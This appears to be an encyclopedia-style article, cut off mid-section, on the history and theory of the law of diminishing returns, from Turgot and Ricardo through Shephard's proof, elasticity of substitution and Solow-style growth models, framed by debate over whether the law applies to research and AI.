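# The law of diminishing returns and the dispute over whether it applies to intelligence

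## What the law says and how economists came to it

Under the law of diminishing returns, an economic principle, a producer who keeps adding one input while holding the others fixed eventually gets less extra output from each addition, as when a farmer adds workers to a fixed area of land. Economists worked this out for farming, in France in the 1760s and in Britain in 1815, and extended it to every input towards the end of the nineteenth century. People now also apply the phrase to scientific research and to intelligence. Some expect more thinking, by humans or by machines, to bring less and less, as more labour on a field does. Others think the comparison with a field is a mistake, or that AI which improves AI could overcome diminishing returns. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what the law means.

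### The modern statement

Carlaw and Lipsey give the standard form of the law in *Returns, Diminishing*. If the techniques of production are given and the amount of one input is fixed, the extra output from each added unit of another input will eventually diminish. They think "Law of Eventually Diminishing Returns" is the more proper name. The word "eventually" matters because, at first, each added unit may bring more extra output than the last.

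A small farm makes the terms concrete. It has 100 acres of wheat land with ploughs and barns, and its yearly harvest in bushels follows a simple rule:

output = 100 × √(number of workers)

Economists call a rule of this kind a production function: it gives the most output obtainable from each combination of inputs.

| Workers | Total output | Marginal product | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
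| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 141 | 41 | 71 |
| 3 | 173 | 32 | 58 |
| 4 | 200 | 27 | 50 |

The marginal product is the extra output from one more worker, with all other inputs fixed. The average product is total output divided by the number of workers. The fourth worker is as strong and willing as the first but has a lower marginal product, because four people now share the land and ploughs that one person had alone.

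Total output on this farm rises with every worker, even though the marginal product falls. The hundred-and-first worker still adds about five bushels to a harvest of 1,000. The harvest also has no ceiling, because quadrupling the number of workers always doubles it. Whether another worker is worth hiring depends on the wage. At a wage of 20 bushels a year, the farmer gains by hiring a sixth worker, who adds 21, and loses by hiring a seventh, who adds slightly less than 20.

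The law describes how output varies with the number of workers on the same farm, in the same state of knowledge. It cannot be used to forecast harvests ten years later, because a better plough or seed changes the production function. It also does not cover what happens when land, ploughs and workers all increase in the same proportion, which economists treat separately as returns to scale.

### Turgot's spring

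Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a French royal administrator who later became finance minister, wrote the earliest full account of the law in 1767. It came out of an essay contest on indirect taxation at the Royal Agricultural Society of Limoges. According to Mises Daily's *The Great, Mighty, Brilliant A.R.J. Turgot* (2011), Turgot disliked the winning essay, by Guérineau de Saint-Péravy, and wrote a set of observations on it. The winner belonged to the physiocrats, a French school whose followers assumed fixed proportions between different kinds of spending. Turgot replied that the proportions vary, and that the produce of the soil does not rise in proportion to what the farmer spends on it.

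In *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15* (1892), Edwin Cannan translated Turgot's central passage. Turgot begins with a well-run farm where every 100 of "advances", the farmer's outlay before the harvest, brings in 250. If the farmer raises the advances step by step, each increase will probably yield less than the last, until a further increase yields nothing. Turgot compared the soil to a spring loaded with one equal weight after another. The first weight may hardly move it. Then the spring gives way, and after that it stiffens, so a weight that would once have bent it an inch now bends it only a small fraction of an inch.

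Turgot also described how returns rise before they fall. Seed thrown on unprepared soil is almost entirely lost. One ploughing helps, and a second and third may multiply the crop four or ten times over, far outpacing the increase in cost. Turgot put the turning point where the produce is greatest relative to the advances, which in modern terms is the peak of the average product. The marginal product usually peaks earlier, and never later. Suppose that six successive ploughings add 5, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 0 bushels. The third adds the most, but the average per ploughing rises until the fourth, because 20 bushels is still more than the average of the first three. Mises Daily takes Turgot's turning point to be the peak of the marginal product, but Cannan's translation does not support that reading.

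Cannan found that none of this influenced the English economists who made the law famous, and wrote that nobody would ever accuse David Ricardo of having read Turgot's remarks on a forgotten prize essay. Accounts differ on a second forerunner, the Scottish agricultural writer James Anderson. Argemí (2002), in *Agriculture, Agronomy, and Political Economy*, credits Anderson with the first clear account, in 1777, of returns that fall as farmers move to worse land, and Turgot with the account of returns that fall on the same land. Cannan denied that Anderson taught the law, citing later writings in which Anderson supposed that more labour on the soil would always increase produce at least proportionately. The two judgements are compatible, because a writer can see that soils differ in quality and still think that any one soil will repay unlimited work.

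### The corn debate and the pamphlets of 1815

In England the law grew out of a dispute over the price of bread. Wheat averaged 45 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in the 1770s and just over 99 shillings from 1810 to 1814, near the end of the wars with France. Landowners responded by enclosing common and waste land. Cannan counted 738 enclosure bills in the twenty years to 1795 and 1,807 in the twenty years after.

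With peace in sight, landowners feared cheap foreign grain and asked Parliament to restrict it. Sir Henry Parnell, who chaired a House of Commons committee on the subject, told the House in 1813 that restriction would eventually make grain cheaper. He reasoned that more capital in farming would lower the cost of grain, just as more capital in manufacturing lowered the cost of goods. Cannan called this "a distinct denial of the law of diminishing returns". The evidence that committees of both Houses gathered in 1814 went against Parnell's view. Farmers were growing a good deal of wheat on cold clay and waste land, at more than the usual expense. One Wiltshire landowner agreed that farmers would withdraw their capital from the inferior soils if prices fell.

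Several economists read the committees' reports and drew a general rule from them. According to *On the origin of the theory of rent in economics*, five pamphlets appeared within three weeks in February 1815. Thomas Malthus published two, on the 3rd and the 10th, Edward West published one on the 13th, and Ricardo published the last on the 24th. The other was Robert Torrens's *An Essay on the External Corn Trade*, which also attributed the high price of corn to the cultivation of poorer soils.

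West's statement is the clearest of them. His *Essay on the Application of Capital to Land* gives the example of £100 spent on a piece of land, which brings back £120. Spending £200 on the same land brings back perhaps £230 rather than £240. The profit grows from £20 to £30, but its rate falls from 20 to 15 per cent because the second £100 earns only £10. West stated explicitly that the total produce keeps rising throughout.

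West also had a short proof. Farmers bring poorer land into use, which they would not do if the best land yielded as much for each new round of work as for the first. The argument is good and needs only that observation and the assumption that farmers look for the best return, but it does not show how steeply returns fall. West did not apply the principle to manufacturing. He held that, leaving aside machinery and the division of labour, a million workmen would make exactly a million times what one workman made.

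Malthus reached the same rule in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Progress of Rent* by comparing land to a series of machines for making corn, gifts of nature with very unequal powers. A country uses the best machines first. As its population grows, the price of corn rises until it is profitable to use worse machines or to get more from the good ones at greater expense. Each further addition to the supply therefore requires more labour and capital, whereas manufactured goods become cheaper almost all the time. The principle did not by itself settle trade policy, since Malthus favoured protecting British farmers and West opposed any great restriction of imports.

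Cannan searched the first edition of Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) and found no trace of the law, though many accounts, including Carlaw and Lipsey's, date Malthus's use of it to that edition. In later editions Malthus remarks that the yearly additions to a country's produce must gradually diminish. This is a different claim, because yearly additions depend on how many people join the work as well as on how much each of them adds. If the workforce of the square-root farm doubles every year, from one to two to four to eight, the harvest rises by 41 bushels, then 59, then 83, even though the marginal product falls at every step.

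### Ricardo's two margins

Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) turned the principle into a theory of how income is distributed. Its preface credits Malthus and West with publishing the true doctrine of rent in 1815. Rent here means only the payment for the natural powers of the soil, not what a tenant pays for barns, drains and fences.

Three fields might yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn with equal capital and labour. As long as there is enough of the first field to feed everyone, nobody pays rent for it. Once population growth forces farmers onto the second field, a farmer can get 90 quarters there rent-free, and so will pay up to 10 quarters to use the first. When the third field comes into use, the rent of the second becomes 10 quarters and the rent of the first rises to 20. Nobody pays rent for the worst field in use. Economists call the point where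 cultivation spreads to worse land the extensive margin.

Returns can also fall as more money is spent on the same land. A tenant who spends £1,000 on a farm gets 100 quarters, a second £1,000 brings 85 more, and a third brings another 75. Rent at this intensive margin follows the same rule. Competition among farmers limits the return on each £1,000 to what the last £1,000 earns, here 75 quarters, and the landlord collects the remaining 25 quarters from the first £1,000 and 10 from the second. Similarly, if each of the four workers on the square-root farm receives what the fourth one adds, wages take about 107 of the 200 bushels and the landlord gets about 93.

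Ricardo concluded that high corn prices cause high rents, not the reverse. The cost of growing the most expensive corn that people still need sets the price, and that corn comes from land, or from a last round of spending, that yields no rent.

Ricardo's discussion of improvements distinguishes the law from changes in returns over time. Suppose four equal portions of capital on a farm yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters, 340 in all, and a better manure then raises the yields to 125, 115, 105 and 95. The law still holds, because each portion still yields 10 quarters less than the one before. But three portions now supply 345 quarters, so the farmer can withdraw the fourth. Rent then falls from 60 quarters to 30, and the yield of the last portion in use, which is the return at the margin, rises by half, from 70 quarters to 105.

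The pamphleteers of 1815 nevertheless believed that improvements would not offset diminishing returns over the long run. West saw most clearly that this needed a separate argument, because machinery and the division of labour might more than offset diminishing returns, just offset them, or fall short. West decided that they fell short, because profits were known to fall as nations grew rich and West could see no other sufficient cause. Ricardo and Malthus agreed that improvements came too seldom to keep up. Cannan judged all three completely wrong, because a steadily shrinking share of the people produced the food in the countries that had grown richer and more populous. Strictly, that evidence shows a rise in the average product of farm workers. Cannan inferred from it that their marginal product had also risen, but this is a modest inference, and anyone who doubts it bears the burden of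 proof. Fetter, in *The Principles Of Economics With Applications To Practical Problems*, later named the mistaken belief "historical diminishing returns" and described how people had turned a true claim about a field of land into a prediction about society.

### From land to every input

The classical economists thought land was special because nobody could make more of it. Towards the end of the nineteenth century, the American economist John Bates Clark extended the law of diminishing returns to labour and capital. He imagined adding workers one by one to a fixed stock of capital, then adding capital bit by bit to a fixed workforce, and concluded that in both cases each addition would raise output by less than the one before. Fetter thought Clark had done more than anyone to develop "a universal law of economic variation".

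The farm can show the symmetry if its rule includes the land:

output = 10 × √(acres × workers)

With 25 workers, the same 100-acre farm produces 500 bushels, of which the last worker adds about 10. If the number of workers stays at 25 and the amount of land varies instead, the first acre adds 50 bushels and the hundredth only about 2.5, because the same people have more land to work. Land therefore also has diminishing returns when labour is fixed.

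Philip Wicksteed, an English economist and Unitarian minister, drew out in 1894 what this meant for incomes. Pay the 25 workers 10 bushels each and 250 remain for the landlord, as Ricardo's theory implies. Pay instead for each of the 100 acres what the last acre adds, 2.5 bushels, and the total is again 250. Rent is no longer a peculiar leftover. The landlord's income follows the same rule as the workers', and either input can play the part of the fixed one. (The two sums match because doubling both inputs on this farm doubles the harvest.)

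Fetter defended the extension by imagining a world without diminishing returns. One hammer could serve in all places at once and pound every nail, so a second would be worthless. People do pay for second hammers, so each hammer must have limited uses. Fetter confined the point to material things. This restriction matters because the text of a book, unlike a single copy, can serve any number of readers at once. Carlaw and Lipsey see no reason why the growth of knowledge should meet diminishing returns as the use of hammers does. Much of the law's extension rested on arguments like Fetter's. Brue (1993), in *Retrospectives*, found that even the economists most responsible for the law defined it loosely and seldom offered empirical evidence for it.

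### Three claims under one name

That looseness has consequences once the subject is research or intelligence, where "diminishing returns" can mean any of three things.

One meaning of diminishing returns is the law proper, in which a fixed input limits what the others can add. Ten astronomers who share one telescope will not observe ten times as much as one astronomer, and extra AI programs that share a fixed stock of computer chips may be limited in the same way. If telescopes or chips are added, the marginal product of the researchers recovers, as it would for farm workers who gained more land.

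People also use "diminishing returns" to mean that discoveries get used up. Researchers tend to find the easier results first, so the remaining ones take more work. This resembles Ricardo's movement from good fields to worse, except that a good field yields its 100 quarters again every year, while a moon of Jupiter can be discovered only once. But a discovery stays useful and may make later ones easier, as the telescope did. Whether research gets harder on balance is therefore a historical question, like the one West and Ricardo answered wrongly about farming, and the law about fixed inputs does not settle it.

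Lastly, the phrase can mean that a problem leaves little room for improvement. A delivery company whose route is already within one per cent of the shortest possible cannot save more than one per cent of the distance, however clever its planners or fast its computers. This limit does not depend on scarce inputs or on running out of easy ideas. The square-root farm has no such limit, since its output can grow past any figure. By contrast, if a planner's savings in miles equal 1,000 × effort ÷ (effort + 10), then 90 units of effort save 900 miles, 990 units save 990, and no amount saves 1,000. Such a ceiling applies to one task at a time, and the same planner may still have a great deal to gain on another.

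If a laboratory doubles its staff and gets only 50% more results, any of these effects could be the cause. Its people may be waiting for instruments, the easy results in its field may be gone, or its measurements may already be close to the best that physics allows. New instruments would help only in the first case.

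## Conditions under which the law holds or fails

Economists have disagreed about what kind of claim the law is. Some considered it a truth of logic, which no experiment could overturn. Others treated it as a modeling assumption or as something farmers had observed. The distinction matters for research and intelligence because a truth of logic would also apply to thinking, while an observation about farming might not.

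### The flowerpot argument

McGraw Hill's *Origin of the Idea*, a companion page to an economics textbook, gives the popular argument that without diminishing returns, you could grow the world's food supply in a flowerpot. If every extra dose of labour, seed and fertiliser added as much to the harvest as the one before, a pot could produce any harvest given enough doses. Nobody can do that, so returns must fall.

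This proves that the product per dose in a pot must eventually fall. It does not show where returns start to fall, how fast, or that they fall steadily. Suppose successive doses add 10, 0, 5, 0, 2.5 and 0 ounces, and so on. The total never reaches 20 ounces, so the pot could not feed the world, yet the marginal product rises again after every dose that adds nothing.

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall used rent to draw a stronger conclusion from a similar argument. If all of a farmer's labour and capital would yield as much on a small plot as on the whole farm, the farmer would give up the rest of the land and save nearly all the rent. Farmers keep paying, so returns must fall over the range that matters to them. The size of the rent also implies a minimum fall. When rent takes a quarter of the produce, a farmer gains by concentrating on less land if the doses of labour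 and capital moved there yield more than three-quarters of what they yielded before. Farmers who know their business and still rent the whole farm must therefore expect those doses to yield three-quarters or less.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises similarly argued in *Epistemological Problems of Economics* that land would be a free good if the law did not hold. Both versions start from the observation that land has a price, so although they are reasonable arguments, they cannot make observation unnecessary.

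### The search for a proof

Mises once told the mathematician Karl Menger that some propositions of economics can be proved, and gave the law of diminishing returns as an example. Menger read the proofs. According to Christian Gehrke (2019) in *Three outstanding NOeG presentations*, he told Vienna's economic society in December 1935 that all of them failed, and he published the criticism in 1936. Menger found that many economists had not properly separated the average product from the marginal product.

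The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell offered one of the better attempts to prove the law. He supposed that ten workers on 100 acres produce 1,000 bushels. Five workers could farm half the land and produce 500 bushels, while the idle half would grow grass worth perhaps 20 more. Five workers would therefore produce the equivalent of 520 bushels, or 104 each, compared with 100 each for ten workers. Wicksell concluded that the law was mathematically necessary.

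Menger granted that the average product must fall under Wicksell's assumptions, which include that half the workers on half the land produce half as much. But the marginal product, which determines whether another worker is worth hiring, need not fall. Suppose that in Wicksell's example the 100 acres grow 40 bushels' worth of grass untended and each worker adds 96 bushels. Five workers then get 520 and ten get 1,000, as before, but the tenth worker adds as much as the first. The average falls only because more workers share the same grass.

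Menger did not think the law was false. A proposition that does not follow from certain premises may still be true, and only experience can show whether it is. Mises, in *Human Action*, reduced the law to the claim that some best combination of inputs exists, and left many other questions about returns to be settled by experience.

Ronald Shephard, a professor of engineering at Berkeley, gave a valid proof in *Proof of the law of diminishing returns* (1970). He starts from a general description of a technology, as the set of all input combinations that can produce each level of output. The proof relies mainly on two premises. The first is that at least one input, or group of inputs, is essential, so there is no output without it. The second is that no efficient way of producing a given output uses an unlimited quantity of any input.

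In baking, for example, every efficient way of making a tonne of bread needs flour, and because these methods all use limited quantities of inputs, there is a minimum amount of flour that will do, say 600 kilograms. A baker with less than that cannot make a tonne, however many ovens and assistants the bakery has, so output has a ceiling. Since output never falls as other inputs are added and never passes this ceiling, beyond some point every further dose of a given size must add less than a dose of that size adds today.

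The flowerpot with its wasted doses satisfies this conclusion, since each positive gain eventually exceeds all later ones. Shephard therefore proved something weaker than the smooth decline in a textbook diagram, which needs extra assumptions that Shephard called "contrived to obtain the result".

Output is also certain to have a ceiling only when the fixed amount is small enough. Shephard constructed a technology in which half a unit of an essential input limits output to about 0.69, no matter how much of the other input a producer adds. With one unit, output is always at least as large as the quantity of the other input, so it has no limit. An input can therefore be essential without limiting output. If producers can do without the fixed inputs altogether, the law of diminishing returns does not follow.

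The law follows logically from its premises, but the premises are claims about how production works, and someone has to check them for each kind of production. Anyone applying Shephard's law to research would first have to identify the essential input and show that its quantity is small enough to matter.

Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist whose 1925 article Gehrke discusses, traced diminishing returns to a different cause, the producer's choices. A farmer who cannot get more land puts the first doses to their best uses and later doses to worse ones, so returns fall because of the order the farmer chose. This explains why the law holds in so many unrelated activities. The explanation works less well when one step prepares for another, as when harrowing helps only after ploughing, because the farmer cannot pick the best step first.

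### What the evidence looks like

Brue found that evidence for the law was scarce, but Marshall gave figures from an agricultural station in Arkansas that had treated four one-acre plots alike except for ploughing and harrowing.

| Cultivation | Bushels per acre | Gain over the plot above |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughed once | 16 | |
| Ploughed once, harrowed once | 18⅓ | 2⅓ |
| Ploughed twice, harrowed once | 21⅔ | 3⅓ |
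| Ploughed twice, harrowed twice | 23¼ | 1 7/12 |

The gains in Marshall's figures rise and then fall, much as Turgot had described. But ploughing and harrowing are different kinds of work, and because each treatment had only one plot, a patch of better soil could explain the pattern. Marshall used the figures only to illustrate what a marginal return is, and they can't support much more than that.

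Later studies of capital provide firmer evidence. Baily and Schultze (1990) found direct support for diminishing returns to physical capital in the record of US growth. In Romer's (1990) regressions, higher investment tended to go with a lower marginal product of capital. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out that investment also speeds technological change, but they suggested that any such effect was too small to cancel the diminishing returns.

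### A fixed input, a fixed technology and equal doses

Whether an input is fixed depends on who is deciding and how long they have. Marshall's example is a manufacturer with three planing machines. He can get more work out of them by saving every minute and paying for overtime, but each further effort brings less. Eventually it is cheaper to buy a fourth machine, and the returns recover. A farmer can likewise rent another field. A country can also build more machines, but Marshall thought it could not get more land.

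The added input also has to be the one in short supply. Marshall compared fertility to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Soil in the Channel Islands was short of phosphoric acid and potash, and more labour alone would not have made up for that. Seaweed supplied much of what was missing, and an acre could then grow £100 worth of early potatoes. Someone who looked only at acreage would have attributed the earlier, lower yields to the land rather than to the lack of potash.

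Mines are a separate case because the fixed input is a stock that gets used up. Marshall reasoned that if one man could empty a reservoir in ten days, ten men could empty it in one. With enough preparation, miners could have raised ten years' supply of coal in a single year with no extra difficulty, but an emptied vein yields nothing more. The limit is on the total, not on how much each miner adds at a given moment, and easy discoveries run out in the same way.

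The law also assumes that methods stay the same. Thomas Coke, an English landowner, showed farmers how to grow wheat well on light soils by planting clover first, and land that people had called poor became more valuable than much of the heavy clay. Comparing yields before and after such a change does not test the law. A growing population also brings farmers roads, markets and knowledge, so Marshall thought that the law applied less sharply to a whole district than to a single farm.

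Finally, the doses must be equal. If a laboratory hires its best applicants first, the tenth researcher may add less than the first because they are less able, even if everyone has instruments. Hiring in the reverse order could hide a real decline in returns. Marshall never found a perfect unit for a dose of labour and capital, and settled for the value of a certain number of days of unskilled work. Measuring in money is easier, but it confuses changes in the quantity of work with changes in its price.

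### How easily one input replaces another

The remaining condition is that the growing input can replace the fixed one only imperfectly. In an extreme case from *Human Action*, dyeing a piece of wool a certain shade takes a certain amount of dye, and any more is useless. At the opposite extreme, if two fuels burn equally well, a fixed supply of one does not lower the value of adding more of the other.

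Economists measure what lies between with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to land, producers who minimise their costs will use about σ% more labour per acre. The standard production function for studying this keeps σ constant. With equal weights on the two inputs, one of them fixed at 1 and the other equal to x, it is

output = (½·x^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

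At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, but as σ approaches 1 the output approaches √x, the shape of the square-root farm. The inputs are complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one. The choice makes a great difference to output:

| Growing input (x) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |

The marginal product starts at 0.5 in every column and keeps falling as x rises, so the law holds in all three. But at x = 100 it is about 0.0002 when σ is 0.5, 0.05 when σ is 1, and 0.275 when σ is 2. Knowing that an input has diminishing returns is therefore very little help in estimating the value of adding more of it.

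Output has a ceiling when σ is below one. In that case ρ is negative, so x^ρ shrinks towards zero as x grows, and only the fixed input's term is left:

output → (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

For σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 2. It rises steeply as σ approaches one, to 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. Two people who agree that the inputs are complements can therefore still disagree enormously about how much there is to gain. (Shephard remarked that output in functions of this family is unbounded with one input fixed, but the algebra shows that this is wrong for σ below one.)

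When σ is above one, output has no ceiling, and the marginal product has a positive floor. Differentiating the function gives

marginal product = ½·(output/x)^(1−ρ)

As x grows, output/x falls towards (½)^(1/ρ). Putting this into the formula shows that the marginal product falls towards the same number:

marginal product → (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−σ/(σ−1))

For σ = 2 the floor is 0.25, so another unit of the input always adds more than that, however much a producer already has. The growing input could produce 0.25 per unit by itself, so the fixed input is not essential and Shephard's theorem does not apply.

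The flowerpot argument is therefore about how well one input can substitute for another. If soil and labour had an elasticity of substitution of 2, the law would hold in the pot, but people could still feed the world from it, using never more than four times as much labour per loaf as at the start. The failure of flowerpot farming is evidence that labour and fertiliser are poor substitutes for soil and sunlight. It is little evidence about other inputs, such as computing hardware and research labour, whose elasticity AI forecasters dispute.

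σ may also vary in real economies. Economists usually estimate it from modest changes in the proportions of inputs, but the ceiling and the floor both depend on what happens when one input becomes a hundred or a million times more plentiful than the other. An estimate of 0.8 from ordinary data therefore does not establish a ceiling of 16.

### Returns to scale and specialisation

Increasing all the inputs together is a separate case. A farmer who doubles land, labour and ploughs can at least run two copies of the old farm and harvest twice as much. The second farm can use the same manual, because knowledge does not have to be doubled. The economist Jacob Viner, whose work Gehrke also discusses, used this replication argument against the idea that large-scale production must become inefficient. He argued that an industry can always build more plants of the old size.

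Constant or increasing returns to scale are compatible with diminishing returns to each input. Suppose output equals (acres × workers)^0.75. Doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2.83, but doubling only the workers multiplies it by 1.68, and with acreage fixed, each additional worker adds less than the one before. A business can therefore become more efficient as it grows, even though it gains less and less from expanding any one input alone.

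Specialisation is the oldest explanation of increasing returns. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a pin factory where ten workers divided the steps among themselves and made about 48,000 pins a day. One untrained person working alone could hardly have made 20. Smith added that the size of the market limits the division of labour. For example, a village that buys a dozen pins a year doesn't have enough work for someone who only sharpens them.

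Allyn Young's *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928) extended the point to tools. Making a hammer to drive a single nail would be wasteful. If the hammer takes an hour to make and saves a minute on each nail, it saves time overall only after sixty nails. Similarly, a factory full of specialised machines makes sense for a very large number of cars but not for a hundred, and making the machines that make those machines may need an even larger market.

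Young argued that the size of a market depends on buying power, and that a country's buying power comes from what it produces. More production therefore widens the market, which makes further specialisation worthwhile, which raises production again. Young summarised this by saying that the division of labour depends largely on the division of labour. He deduced from this that growth is itself a major source of growth (Sandilands, 2000).

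Young thought the process could continue even with a constant population and no new discoveries, as long as people wanted more of the products and returns kept increasing. But it would take time, because workers have to learn new trades and somebody has to accumulate the capital. An industrial dictator with perfect foresight could speed it up somewhat, but could not fit half a century's progress into a few years. None of this contradicts the law, because both the inputs and the organisation of work change.

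It is harder to say how common increasing returns are. Sraffa wrote in 1926 that most makers of consumer goods would happily produce more at the current price, but were held back by the difficulty of selling more. He based this on everyday business experience, not measurement, but it fits badly with the idea that rising costs usually limit a firm. Heal (1998), in *The Economics of Increasing Returns*, points out that Smith celebrated both specialisation and the invisible hand of competition, although increasing returns undermine the efficiency of competitive markets. If the largest firm has the lowest costs, it can drive out its rivals.

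### Learning by doing

Costs can also fall because people get better at the work. In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an airframe depends on how many of the same type the makers have already built. According to *Learning by Doing* (2011), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, the labour for the nth airframe is proportional to n^(−1/3). Each doubling of the number built cuts the labour for the next one by about 21%, and the eighth takes half as much as the first. Over a long production run, twice as much total labour therefore builds about 2.8 times as many airframes.

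The other classic case is the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year for 15 years, or roughly 35% in all, without new investment. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), Kenneth Arrow used such cases to build a theory of growth in which experience raises productivity.

Learning differs from an advantage of size. *Learning by Doing* (2025), a chapter on business economics, notes that two firms of the same size today may have very different amounts of experience. An observer who counted only hours of labour would see returns rise as workers learned, but this does not break the law of diminishing returns, because experienced workers are in effect using a better technique.

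Experience also has diminishing returns. Under Wright's rule, the first 21% saving takes one extra airframe, but after the thousandth airframe, another 21% saving takes a thousand more. Arrow held that people learn by trying to solve problems, and that repeating essentially the same problem brings sharply diminishing returns. A workforce that always builds the same airframe should therefore learn less from each new one, and it can keep learning quickly only if the work keeps changing.

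## Capital, shared knowledge and long-run growth

Marshall's manufacturer escaped diminishing returns by buying a fourth planing machine. A country can also keep building machines, but it has a limited number of people to run them. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the American economist Robert Solow worked out how this limit affects growth, and most later theories start from his answer.

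### Why saving alone cannot sustain growth

In Solow's model the economy makes a single good, which people either consume or add to the stock of capital. Returns to scale are constant, so twice the capital and twice the workers produce twice the output. Suppose that the number of workers and the state of technology never change, and that

output per worker = (capital per worker)^(1/3)

The exponent means that a third of all income goes to the owners of capital if they earn its marginal product. People save and invest 20% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year.

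| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Investment | Wear | Net change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.35 | −0.75 |

Capital stops changing when investment just replaces what wears out. Writing k for capital per worker, this happens when

0.2 × k^(1/3) = 0.05 × k, so k^(2/3) = 4 and k = 8

Output per worker is then 2. An economy with less capital than this builds it up, and one with more lets it run down, so both end at the same point, which economists call the steady state. (Solow's original version has a growing workforce instead of wear. New workers need equipment just as worn-out machines need replacing, and the algebra is the same.)

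If people now double their saving rate to 40%, k^(2/3) rises to 8 and capital per worker to about 22.6. Output per worker rises 41%, to about 2.83, but the faster growth is temporary.

| Years after the change | Output per worker | Annual growth at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 2.27 | 0.9% |
| 25 | 2.50 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2.69 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 0.03% |

Achieving the gain also means that consumption per worker drops at once from 1.6 to 1.2. It takes about 45 years to recover and ends only 6% higher than it began.

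This overturned a conclusion that economists had drawn from the earlier work of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, which assumed that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of capital. On that assumption, a country with spare workers could double its growth rate by doubling its saving. In *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled finding this implausible. With diminishing returns, the long-run growth of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress. If technology raises the output of given capital and labour by 1% a year, output per worker in the example grows by 1.5% a year, because people invest part of the extra income in more capital. But the model does not explain where the technology comes from.

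Diminishing returns to capital do not always stop growth, even with fixed technology. Solow's 1956 article includes a case in which capital substitutes so easily for labour that output per worker rises for ever. The production function with σ = 2 in the previous section can behave this way, because an extra unit of capital always adds more than 0.25 to output. If people save 40% of output, they eventually invest about 0.10 a year for every unit of capital they own, and only 0.05 wears out, so growth never falls below 5% a year. If they save 10%, they eventually invest too little to replace what wears out, and growth stops. Growth stops in the main example because the marginal product keeps falling towards zero.

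### A broader definition of capital

How fast returns to capital fall is partly an empirical question. Paul Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, compared the United States with the Philippines, where output per head in 1960 was about a tenth as high. If both countries had the same technology and capital's exponent in the production function was 0.4, American workers must have had far more capital, with a far lower marginal product. The United States would then have had to invest about 30 times as large a share of its output as the Philippines to grow equally fast. In fact it invested at most twice as large a share.

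Either the two countries did not have the same technology, or returns to capital fall more slowly than the model assumes. Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil took the second view and counted education as a kind of capital. They estimated exponents of about a third each for physical capital, human capital and plain labour, which gives capital in the broad sense an exponent of two-thirds. This matters a great deal for the value of saving. Doubling the saving rate multiplies long-run output per worker by

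2^(a/(1 − a)), where a is capital's exponent

The result is 1.41 when a is one-third, 4 when it is two-thirds and 512 when it is 0.9. Growth still ends in each case, but after a much larger rise when a is higher.

When a equals one, growth does not end at all. This is the AK model, named after its production function:

output = A × K

K is capital in the broad sense, and A is a constant here. Output is proportional to capital, so the marginal product of capital is always A. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the growth rate as the saving rate times A, minus the rate of wear. If A is 0.35, saving is 20% and wear is 5%, the economy grows by 2% a year forever. Doubling the saving rate permanently raises growth to 9%, whereas in Solow's example it added nothing to long-run growth.

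The AK model does not contradict the law of diminishing returns, because it has no fixed input. *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (Rebelo, 1990) analyses a version in which people can accumulate every input to production. If they add machines without adding skills, each extra machine may still add less output than the last, but they can add both.

Rebelo also showed that growth can continue in an economy that uses land, as long as people can make a core of capital goods without using any fixed input, directly or indirectly. Suppose that machines and skills alone produce more machines and skills, while consumption goods also need land and their output is proportional to √(capital × land). If capital grows by 4% a year, consumption grows by about 2%, so the fixed land slows consumption growth but doesn't stop it. A country with more land consumes more but grows at the same rate.

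### The problem of exact proportionality

The AK model needs an exponent on capital of exactly one, which Solow (1994) considered very implausible in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*. He calculated that with an exponent of 1.05, raising capital by 20% raises output by slightly more than 21%, which might be impossible to distinguish from strict proportionality in data. But with that exponent, a saving rate of 10% and a capital stock worth one year's output, the economy reaches infinite output in about 200 years. With an exponent below one, growth eventually stops.

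An exponent slightly below one slows growth only gradually. If the exponent in the numerical example is 0.95 instead of one, and capital again starts out growing at 2% a year, its growth rate takes more than 200 years to fall to 1%. By the time growth stops, output has risen about 600-fold. Solow's argument is therefore decisive against the AK model as a theory of permanent growth, but much weaker against using it as an approximation for a few decades.

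The estimates are a bigger problem for that more modest use. Those that Romer reviewed in 1994 put the exponent on capital, broadly defined, between about 0.67 and 0.8, which is not close to one. They depend on assumptions about how technology spreads between countries.

### From knowledge as capital to ideas as designs

Romer's first attempt to explain long-run growth, *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986), treated knowledge as a form of capital whose marginal product may rise. Research itself still had diminishing returns, since doubling the resources devoted to it at a given time does not double the new knowledge. Each firm's discoveries also helped other firms, because no firm can perfectly patent its knowledge or keep it completely secret.

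The historical evidence was a comparison of growth in output per hour worked, each time in the country with the highest productivity:

| Leading country | Period | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1700–1785 | −0.07% |
| United Kingdom | 1785–1820 | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom | 1820–1890 | 1.4% |
| United States | 1890–1979 | 2.3% |

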